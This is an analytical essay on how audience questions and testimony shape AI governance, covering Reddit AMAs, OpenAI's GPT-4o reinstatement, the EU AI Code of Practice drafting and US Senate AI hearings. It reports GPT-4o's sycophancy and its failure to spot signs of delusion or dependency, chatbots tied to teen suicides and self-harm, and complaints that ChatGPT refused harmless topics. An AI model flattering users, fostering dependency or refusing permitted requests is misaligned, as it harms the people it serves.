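Arumae and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could predict a host's choices. They took 300 pairs of questions posted close together in the same AMA, one answered by the host and one ignored, and five paid workers judged which the host would answer. At least four of the five agreed on 63% of pairs, well above the 37.5% expected from guessing, so the workers shared some idea of what would attract an answer. But their majority choice matched the host's on only 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that hosts may choose questions that help them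 promote their own opinions, and that the audience may have wanted different questions answered. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since a host might also skip a question because it is difficult or private.

The two studies show that hosts have their own preferences about which questions to answer. Neither study used a question's votes to predict whether it would get an answer, so they don't show how often those preferences override a popularity ranking.

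Hosts may face less pushback in science sessions than in celebrity ones. infoDOCKET's *An emerging form of public engagement with science* (2019) describes research by Hara, Abbazio and Perkins, who analyzed six r/science AMAs and surveyed scientists who had hosted sessions. SciCommBites' *r/science Let's Talk Science Communication (AMA)* reports that questions seeking information received direct answers and that fewer posts sought a discussion. The r/science format also makes it easy to presume that a guest is credible and to defer to their expertise, though The Independent pointed out that AI was not Hawking's field. A deferential audience may be slow to object when a host skips a question.

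Ranking can also keep people from seeing a whole session. An r/science AMA depended on reaching Reddit's front page, where most people would see it. The forum ended the series in May 2018, and its head moderator blamed changes to Reddit's ranking that had made the sessions far less visible.

### OpenAI's users ask for GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5. Conversations that had used those models then opened in GPT-5.

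Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and several colleagues came to Reddit the next day to talk about the new model, GPT-5. According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, the biggest recurring theme was the demand to restore GPT-4o. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". In a comment that Willison quotes, another user made the more practical argument that some people relied on GPT-4o for creative work, emotional nuance and roleplay, and did not need a model designed for coding.

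Altman first replied that OpenAI was working on something. Shortly before noon Pacific time, he wrote that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that subscribers could select it again by August 11. On August 12, Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users and promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI also doubled the Plus plan's usage limits for GPT-5 and promised to make GPT-5's tone warmer.

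The main safety question in the coverage was a complaint that ChatGPT had too many restrictions. A user said it had flagged a discussion of the painter Gauguin. Altman agreed that the filters needed work, but said the boundary was often blurry. Neither TechRadar nor Ticong mentions a question about dangerous misuse, independent testing or government oversight. Both reported what came up most, so such questions may have been asked but attracted little attention.

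### Did the voting work?

There is a good argument that it did. Altman later told Platformer that OpenAI had expected almost everyone to be happy with an upgrade and had not considered how attached some users were to particular models. The users therefore knew something important that OpenAI did not. They asked for a specific change, and the person who could make it was reading the thread. In a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on. He went further in remarks reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025).

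A more representative process, such as a random sample of the public, might have done worse, because it would have included few people who used GPT-4o heavily enough to miss it and would have taken weeks to organize. A popularity ranking works well in a case like this, where many people have the same problem and the number affected is itself a reason to act. It was less suited to Hawking's session, where people asked for predictions and explanations, because the number of people curious about a prediction is a poor measure of its importance.

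Repetition, which moderators usually treat as a nuisance, also helped here. If someone had merged the requests for GPT-4o into one neutral question, Altman would have seen the subject but less of the anger.

The effect of the votes themselves is less clear. TechRadar judged the main topics by how often and how passionately people raised them, and did not report vote totals. Some users were canceling their subscriptions, and the complaints had spread beyond the AMA. Altman might have made the same decision after reading an unranked list of questions, or without holding a session.

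The session is also weak evidence of what most users wanted. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and those content with GPT-5 had less reason to join the thread. Altman told Platformer that only a very small percentage of people had "parasocial relationships" (one-sided emotional bonds) with a model. But that percentage leaves out people who preferred GPT-4o for their work, so it doesn't show that demand for GPT-4o was rare.

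A more serious objection is that a popular request can conflict with users' interests. The week before, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The blogger Zvi wrote in *GPT-5* that the viral complaints were about losing the model's sycophancy, or tendency to flatter. Someone who had become dependent on the model would have had a strong reason to ask for it back. OpenAI was not necessarily wrong to restore it, because suddenly losing a source of emotional support can also do harm. But votes could not show which harm was greater, and the coverage doesn't describe Altman discussing that question in the thread.

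Reddit users got much less from a later OpenAI session about GPT-5.1. The Decoder reports that the session drew more than 1,200 comments and over 1,300 downvotes within hours, mostly from people angry about OpenAI's safety rules and its policy on models. Staff answered only a small fraction of the comments and left many of the most upvoted questions unanswered. The votes showed what users wanted to know, but OpenAI had no obligation to respond. The earlier demand may have succeeded partly because OpenAI could meet it simply by turning an old model back on.

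In both sessions, the reported safety complaints were about restrictions that users experienced themselves, which is what self-selection would produce. Customers notice when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, but people whom a restriction protects from a scam or cyberattack have no reason to join a thread about the product.

### Questions about surveillance and weapons in 2026

On February 28, 2026, Altman held another AMA, this time on X, and the questions were largely about governance. The day before, OpenAI had announced a deal to let the US military use its models on classified networks. Its rival Anthropic had just refused a similar agreement because it wanted explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that decide to strike without human oversight. OpenAI said its deal kept the same limits in a different way, but many people were unconvinced.

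Kahn (2026) describes some of the exchanges in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Skeptics asked what would happen if military intelligence used OpenAI's models to analyze data that anyone can buy, such as phone locations. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company could not prevent an agency from buying such data, but that its contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Altman said many questions touched on whether the government should nationalize AI development. He thought it might be better for a government project to build AI with general human-level abilities, but did not expect this to happen. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he also pledged OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal.

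By Monday evening Altman was calling the rushed deal "opportunistic and sloppy". Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working with the department on additions to the agreement, including one to prevent the use of its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. As with GPT-4o, the questions were only one source of pressure. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, and Anthropic's Claude had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store.

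Kahn does not say how many questions Altman received or mention a vote deciding which ones he answered, so the coverage can't show what the session left out. One of Altman's replies went to Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, whose name would have stood out in any list.

The February session on X centered on subjects that had been missing from reports of the GPT-5 session in August, although the company and its chief executive were the same. The audience was different, but the more obvious change was in the news. OpenAI had just taken away a popular model before the August session, and had just signed a military contract before the February one. Both times people asked about what had happened the day before. Hawking, by contrast, had two months to choose which questions to answer, so he could ignore the day's events, including his own letter about weapons. When the audience sets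 the agenda within hours, even a serious concern is at a disadvantage if no recent event has raised it.

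## Upvoted questions in the drafting of the EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. About 1,000 people took part when the drafting began in 2024, and upvotes helped decide which of their questions the drafters discussed in meetings. Unlike the questions put to Hawking, which could at most be answered, these might change a text that companies would use to comply with the law.

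The European Commission published the finished code on July 10, 2025, in three chapters (European Commission, 2025, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. The chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as a loss of human control over AI. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the AI Act, but they have to show another way that they comply. By early 2026, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

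The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, ran the process. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they wrote the drafts. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how companies should assess systemic risks, reduce them, and manage them internally.

### Meetings, written comments and workshops

People had to sign up by August 25, 2024. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required them to show that they were eligible. Organizations also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that try to influence EU policy. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on September 30, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The AI Office later counted more than 1,400 stakeholders in total, in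 a closing message reposted in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

These participants, together called the Plenary, could join any of the working groups, which met online to discuss each draft. They could comment during a meeting or in writing within two weeks. The AI Office received more than 1,600 written responses over three rounds. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked people how much they agreed with each measure in the draft and limited comments on the whole draft to 2,000 characters. That made it easier to suggest changes to a measure than to raise a concern the draft had left out.

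Model providers could do all of this and also met the chairs in separate workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) describes discussions in which the chairs asked guiding questions, based for example on providers' earlier submissions. Participants could not reveal who had said what. The AI Office promised everyone in the Plenary high-level minutes.

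### Ten questions per meeting

The fullest account of how the working groups took questions is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. They interviewed participants and read confidential lobbying papers. Participants had to submit questions in advance through Slido, where others could upvote them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten during a meeting, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said they could respond to speakers only with emojis.

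The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes a process that sounds more open, in which participants in the November meetings could give verbal feedback, ask the chairs questions and answer polls. This is compatible with Corporate Europe Observatory's account, which also mentions speaking slots. Some participants apparently could speak, but only if they had applied. The application deadline sometimes passed before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion, so people had to apply without having read it.

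The evidence for the top-ten rule is fairly weak. It comes from one report by critics of the process, who don't say which source described the rule. Neither they nor the AI Office has published a list of questions with vote totals, so readers can't check how often the AI Office passed over a popular question or which subjects ranked just below the top ten.

Even so, the rule gives a rough idea of how scarce the slots were. The AI Office counted 18 working group meetings and plenaries. If it took ten questions at every one, there was room for 180 questions, or about one for every eight stakeholders. Stakeholders could raise far more in written comments, but no one had to respond to those in front of the other participants.

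### How one bloc can fill all ten slots

A top-ten rule can shut out a sizable minority. Suppose 1,000 people vote on questions for a meeting, including one bloc of 450 and another of 110. Each bloc submits ten questions, and its members upvote all ten and no others. The other 440 people spread their votes, and none of their questions gets more than 50. The larger bloc's questions then fill all ten places.

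If everyone in the two blocs upvotes all ten of their bloc's questions, the larger bloc's questions get 450 votes each and the smaller bloc's get 110 each, so the larger bloc takes every slot. A proportional split would give the larger bloc four or five slots and the smaller bloc about one. To get even one question onto the slate, the smaller bloc would need support from at least 341 of the 440 other voters.

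The result depends on how well the larger bloc coordinates. In the table below, members of the larger bloc each upvote fewer of their ten questions, with their votes spread evenly across the ten. Members of the smaller bloc still upvote all of their own questions.

| Questions each member of the larger bloc upvotes | Votes for each of its questions | Votes for each of the smaller bloc's questions | Slots for larger / smaller bloc |
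|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 450 | 110 | 10 / 0 |
| 3 | 135 | 110 | 10 / 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | 0 / 10 |

In the bottom row, 11% of the voters take all the slots because the larger bloc splits its votes. Selecting questions in proportion to their support would avoid both extremes.

Some participants found it harder to coordinate than others. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that she asked for a full list of individual participants and never received one. To find allies, she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the entire process, while large companies had bigger teams. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in lobbying papers about the code. The investigators saw this as proof of coordination, though the companies could also have copied the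 wording from a third party. The investigators did not report that anyone coordinated votes on Slido.

### How large was each side?

The 450 and 110 in the example roughly match one published estimate of who took part. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* puts civil society organizations at 11% of participants and industry at nearly half, without giving a source. But CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* puts industry at only about 20%. The estimates may differ because they count different things, such as organizations and individual people, or because only one includes trade associations in industry.

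With 200 members instead of 450, the larger bloc could still fill all ten slots and leave none for the smaller one, but each member would have to upvote at least six of the bloc's questions instead of three.

A bigger problem with the example is that each side included groups with different interests. CSIS divides industry into providers whose models pose systemic risks, other model providers, businesses that build on the models, and the open-source community. A small company that builds on another company's model may want the provider to disclose more about the model. On the other side, copyright holders' organizations cared about rules on training data, while other groups focused on discrimination or children's safety.

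In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google objected that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory calls this superficial, but its own figures support Google on the numbers. The AI Office approached nearly 400 organizations. The provider workshops included 15 US companies, nearly half of those invited, which implies a little over 30 providers, or about 8% of the organizations. In a Slido vote, providers would have been a small minority unless other companies backed their questions. Outside Slido, they had direct access to the chairs, which probably mattered more.

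### How discrimination became an optional risk

The drafting involved a fight over which risks companies must check for. The AI Office influenced this choice before anyone upvoted a question, because the call for participants had asked the working group on risk assessment to start from a list the office proposed.

In December 2024 the chairs split the list into two tiers in the second draft. Companies that signed the code would have to assess and reduce the risks in the upper tier, which included nuclear risks, a loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. The lower tier, "additional risks for consideration", carried much weaker obligations and covered other threats to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

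Google and Microsoft argued that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the optional tier. In the third draft, published in March 2025, the chairs moved it there but kept loss of human oversight in the mandatory tier. Under that draft, a company had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest pointed out that the companies would decide what was foreseeable.

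Civil society groups and several academics objected in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. They also objected to making it optional for companies to assess the risks of child sexual abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. They warned that an outside assessor would examine only the risks the company had selected.

The letter answers three arguments for the change:

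- Many companies already use safety frameworks with a similar list of risks, so adopting that list makes compliance easier. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks cited in support fail to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse material.
- Risks to rights arise mostly in finished products, so the businesses that build those products should deal with them. The signatories replied that such risks also depend on how a company trains and adjusts the model.
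- Systemic risks must come from a model's most advanced capabilities. The signatories replied that the Act also covers risks that are serious because so many people use the model.

The disagreement about products is partly about who can fix a problem. Suppose a recruiting program built on a general-purpose model ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. The program causes the harm, and its maker can test it for bias. But if the bias comes from the model's training data, it may reappear in hundreds of other products, and only the model's provider can remove it at the source. This is a good reason to require checks at both levels, as the signatories wanted.

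The European AI Office's call supports the signatories' reading of "systemic". It listed advanced capabilities, wide reach and foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, any one of which could make a risk systemic. However, the call only summarized the Act and had no legal force.

No source shows that the question filter caused discrimination to move to the optional tier. The investigators don't report that Slido voters pushed questions about discrimination down the ranking, or that the AI Office skipped them. They document pressure only through other routes, including lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments. Lobbying may not have caused the change either, since the chairs gave their own reasons for it. The AI Office could help clarify the filter's role by publishing the ranked questions from the risk assessment group's meeting on January 15, 2025, which took place between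 the two drafts.

The European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the final code's references to "democratic processes" and "harmful manipulation" but found them too vague to protect elections.

### Did everyone have the same access?

The Commission rejected the charge that it had favored large technology companies. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage through the same channels, as Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim seems inconsistent with the Commission's own announcements, in which it invited model providers to workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

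A better defense is that the companies had to carry out the rules and knew the most about their models. The Act also treats participants differently, since it lets the AI Office invite all model providers to take part in the drafting and allows civil society, academics and others to support the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the result as a possible compromise, because the AI Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which it did not have to do.

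That defense doesn't apply to the missing minutes. In December 2024, nearly two months after the first provider workshop, the Commission still said it would share them. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2025 that participants had not received them. Without minutes, civil society groups could not respond to what providers had told the chairs.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned to hold one, along with another for businesses that build on the models. Van der Geest said officials told the groups at their workshop that only minor changes were still possible. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading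 US companies and giving them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, one of the groups behind the letter on the third draft.

Outside observers were more positive about the process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls it transparent and inclusive and recommends that other governments learn from it. It reports that some people praised the process's inclusiveness but said that the pace and the technical knowledge required made it hard to take part. It also calls for the AI Office to help produce a public report on how to keep an inclusive consultation from becoming overcrowded and which meetings should be open.

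Critics of Slido have to address overcrowding, since 1,000 people cannot all speak at one meeting. The AI Office needed some filter, but it could have reserved slots for smaller groups and published the questions it did not take.

### The consultants and the next code

The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. According to the insiders who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, these contractors collected questions for the meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments, so they handled material at two of the filters.

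In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns money from generative AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. Nobody has reported that the contractors dropped or distorted a question, and the complaint was not about Slido.

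The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI. None concerns the consultants, though one examines possible gaps between the code and the Act, including on reporting energy use.

The Commission was more open when it began work on another code, about labeling AI-generated content. After the workshops in November 2025, it posted online the two records that participants had complained about not getting, the minutes and a list of participants, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). Providers and civil society attended these workshops together, and the chairs invited written submissions. The Commission's summary does not cover how the chairs chose questions or whether participants voted on them.

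## Who testified at the US Senate's AI hearings and forums

Anyone who registered for the drafting of the EU code could upvote questions, but the public has no such vote at a US Senate hearing. Senators ask the questions, and only a small number of invited witnesses can testify.

Invitations to testify can affect legislation. In September 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a framework for AI laws, thanked the witnesses at his hearings for their help and said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others", according to Ban, Park and You in *Hearings on the Hill*.

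### How a hearing gets its subject and witnesses

A Senate committee's chair sets its agenda and schedule, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of guides from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. A committee may receive hundreds of legislative proposals. Reasons for choosing a subject include its importance to the nation, the president's initiatives, pressure from constituents and interest groups, and the chair's own interests.

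Staff then look for witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a formal invitation. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees generally try to include a range of views but may invite only people who share one view. They sometimes add a celebrity to attract press coverage. In a checklist, the Congressional Research Service (2026) advises staff to select witnesses together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders", which probably favors people those insiders already know.

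Senate rules entitle the minority party to call its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing if most of its members on the committee ask before the hearing ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015) explains that senators rarely invoke this rule because the majority usually agrees to invite some of the minority's witnesses. But the committee can hold every witness to the announced subject. If the chair calls a hearing on AI and national security, for example, the committee can stop an expert on hiring discrimination invited by the minority from discussing hiring.

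Senators' questions are also limited. Staff often draft them, and senators typically take turns by party and seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival. Some committees give each senator five minutes per witness until everyone has had a turn. According to the Congressional Research Service, senators can send further questions in writing after the hearing, and committees may include the answers in the published record.

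### Congressional witnesses since 1960

In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 House, Senate and joint hearings from 1960 to 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by affiliation. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. Corporations, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17%, and think tanks and universities 8%. Private citizens without an affiliation made up 2.8% and labor unions 2.3%. About a fifth as many people testify now as in the late 1970s.

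The type of witness affects the kind of information a committee gets. In transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016, Ban and colleagues counted words that tend to occur in analytical statements, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could prove wrong. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, and the method doesn't check whether any claim is true. In their book, Ban and colleagues add that citizens offer more anecdotes and personal experience.

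They also studied what changes the mix of witnesses at House hearings on legislation. When a committee was exploring a subject without a specific bill, it invited more federal officials, researchers and corporations. When it had a bill, it called more witnesses overall, and a larger share came from unions, trade associations and membership groups. The researchers attribute this to committees first wanting to learn about a policy, and later wanting to know who will support it and to build a case for it.

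Party politics also affected who testified. When the House majority and the president came from different parties, the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share of researchers rose by about 2. The drop in officials occurred mainly on subjects the president had made a priority. Committees seem to have avoided giving the other party's administration a platform.

Congress's own expertise also seems to have affected who testified. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on emerging technologies. The share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then fell by at least 24% at the two House committees that had relied on the office most, compared with other committees. Ban and colleagues think this happened because those committees had lost the staff who helped them find the right experts. The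 finding rests on only two committees, so something else particular to them may have contributed. But if the explanation is correct, a committee without technical staff may find it easier to invite the head of a famous AI company than to work out which researcher to call.

### The six Oversight of AI hearings

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed all 15 hours of them and concluded that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Her text gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Her appendix names 21:

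| Type of witness | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Technology executives | 8 | From OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Resemble AI, Reality Defender and Deep Media |
| Academics with industry ties, by Leach's classification | 2 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio |
| Other academics | 3 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis |
| News and broadcasting | 3 | From Condé Nast and two trade associations |
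| State government | 1 | New Hampshire's secretary of state |
| Witnesses at the "insiders" hearing | 4 | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders, David Evan Harris |

Whether the industry dominated depends on who counts as industry. Executives made up 8 of the 21 witnesses, or 38%. The share rises to 48% if Marcus and Bengio are included, and to 62% if the three insiders whom Leach links to technology companies are included too. But people who have left a company may criticize it, so the 62% figure is a poor guide to whose interests the witnesses served.

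The list looks unusual next to the historical data. Counting the three witnesses from the news business, 11 of the 21 (52%) came from companies or trade associations, compared with 17% of all witnesses since 1960. Seven (33%) had a university or research institute as their main affiliation, compared with 8%. No federal official testified, although officials are normally the largest group. The sample is very small, but companies and academics seem to have taken seats that federal agencies would usually fill. No witness came from a labor union or testified simply as a person affected by AI.

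None of the six hearing titles names a bill, which suggests the hearings were exploratory. Exploratory hearings tend to attract federal officials as well as companies and researchers, so this doesn't explain why no officials testified. Party politics doesn't explain it either, since Democrats held both the Senate and the White House.

The choice of witnesses also depended heavily on the subject of the hearing. At the hearing on election deepfakes, three of the four witnesses ran AI companies. At the one on journalism, the witnesses were three representatives of the news business and a journalism professor.

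### Three shared assumptions

Leach looked for ideas about AI that company representatives put forward and senators repeated. She found three:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification.
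- AI is inevitable. William Dally of NVIDIA said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said he did not think a pause in AI development would happen, though some experts had called for one.
- AI should promote American values and help the country compete with China, an idea that Leach calls AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta of Deep Media warned against copying China's regulations. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

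Leach argues that these assumptions pushed existing harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage, out of the discussion. If AI is unstoppable and will cure diseases, there seems little point in asking whether companies should build it more slowly. This resembles the power Bachrach and Baratz described, which keeps some options from coming up for a decision.

Leach's quotes show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but they don't establish who influenced whom. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, and Dally mentioned it at the third. Coons also made his remarks about China at the first hearing, while Gupta didn't testify until the fifth. Some people outside the industry shared some of the same assumptions. Russell, a computer scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause, estimated that AI with general human-level abilities would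 be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

The method is also limited because Leach coded the transcripts alone and picked quotes to illustrate each theme, without counting how many statements supported or contradicted it. A second coder might have given more weight to warnings, such as Altman's remark that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world. Leach is openly critical of the industry and began with theories about hidden power, so she was more likely to see shared beliefs as misunderstandings, though some may be widely shared because they are true.

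### The AI Insight Forums

While Blumenthal was holding public hearings, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties hosted nine private AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists about 163 guests, who filled 165 places because two of them attended twice.

The first forum had 22 guests, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. More than 65 senators attended, and they could submit written questions but not ask any in the room. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed-door sessions for "tech giants" a "terrible precedent" for developing legislation and questioned why even the press was shut out.

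Schumer defended the forums by saying that traditional committee hearings were not enough for a technology this important, and that the forums would "supercharge" the committees' work and build consensus. Some evidence supports him. Senator Cynthia Lummis had expected the first forum to be useless but said she learned a lot. Ban and colleagues also found that committees use public hearings to promote their parties' agendas, which suggests an argument for meeting in private.

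The guest lists were more balanced than Warren's criticism of the first forum might suggest. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from academia. Unions had 13 of the first 127 places, or 10%, more than four times their share of congressional witnesses since 1960.

Far fewer senators attended the later forums. Roughly two thirds of the Senate attended the first, where about 60% of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies. For the eighth forum, Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts. Counting guests therefore overstates the attention unions and civil society groups received.

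Inviting more people also left less time for each. The fourth forum gave 16 guests two hours, or seven and a half minutes per person. At the Oversight of AI hearings, 21 witnesses shared 15 hours, or about 43 minutes each, including senators' questions. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more at the fourth forum about unfair lending algorithms but didn't have time to raise her hand again. The loose format made it easier for one guest to talk at length, and other guests told Miller's publication, Tech Policy Press, that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI had spoken a good deal.

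At the eighth forum, Schumer asked the 17 guests to state in 30 seconds or less their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", rough estimates of the chances that highly capable AI will end in catastrophe or turn out well. Russell said afterwards that the people who answered zero for doom were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Okezue Bell, the president of Fidutam, said guests disagreed about whether to focus on such scenarios or on nearer concerns such as discrimination and disinformation. Outsiders have no public transcript to check these accounts against, as they would for an open hearing, where Senate rules require committees to post a transcript or recording within 21 business days.

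### How companies influence the agenda

Companies can affect a hearing before anyone chooses a witness, by influencing how officials define the problem. Leach cites *Industry Unbound*, Ari Waldman's 2021 book about privacy and the technology industry. Waldman found that at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020, executives promoted the idea that privacy means users controlling what they disclose. Senators who accept this definition will discuss better consent forms and may never ask whether a company should collect the data at all. According to Waldman, the Federal Trade Commission adopted the same view.

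In March 2020 a national commission on AI and security, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that the government fund a national AI research infrastructure. Leach, drawing on an article by Meredith Whittaker, argues that the commission presented the proposal as a way to "democratize" research, although it suited the largest companies.

In December 2023 Schmidt was a guest at the ninth Insight Forum, on national security. Schumer emphasized competition with China in his opening remarks, then asked Schmidt the first few questions. Attendees told Tech Policy Press that Schmidt and most of the technology representatives called for more government funding. Michèle Flournoy, a former defense official, said in an interview that the companies largely wanted reforms that would make the Pentagon a better customer. Only two of the 21 guests came from civil liberties groups,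 and only one came from a union. The union's president, Matthew Biggs, objected to spending billions without strict oversight, but there was little discussion of whether to increase military AI funding at all.

These accounts come from only a few guests, and Schumer may have had his own reasons for emphasizing China. Still, the accounts suggest that companies can influence an agenda without separate meetings like the provider workshops in Brussels.

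### Parents testify about chatbots

Three of the five witnesses at a Senate hearing on September 16, 2025, were parents whose children had used chatbots (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Matthew Raine's son Adam, aged 16, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's son Sewell, aged 14, had died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions. The third parent testified as Jane Doe. Her son had harmed himself after using Character.AI and was living in a residential treatment center. The other witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

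The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, said he had invited the companies and asked Zuckerberg directly to come or send someone, but none of them took part. The day before the hearing, the subcommittee had not released its witness list, and Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) still expected industry representatives.

The parents raised concerns that a panel of experts would probably have missed. Doe had set screen time limits and parental controls, and the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so the usual precautions had failed. She said Character.AI then forced her family into private arbitration under a contract that her son had supposedly signed at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia said she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets, according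 to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. Families run into such obstacles when they try to hold a company responsible, but a researcher who tests chatbots would have little reason to encounter them.

Personal testimony can also persuade a committee to act. Senator Dick Durbin recalled that the Judiciary Committee, which rarely agreed on anything, had voted unanimously for action to protect children. He credited families whose stories had made a distant issue feel personal.

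But three families can't show how common these harms are, even though Garcia said that her case was not isolated and that she had spoken with parents across the country. Vivid cases can also make a harm seem more common than it is. All three families had sued, so their accounts included allegations that had not been tested at trial, and no witness spoke for the companies. The subcommittee also heard from no one who felt that a chatbot had helped them, although a month earlier many GPT-4o users had protested about losing it.

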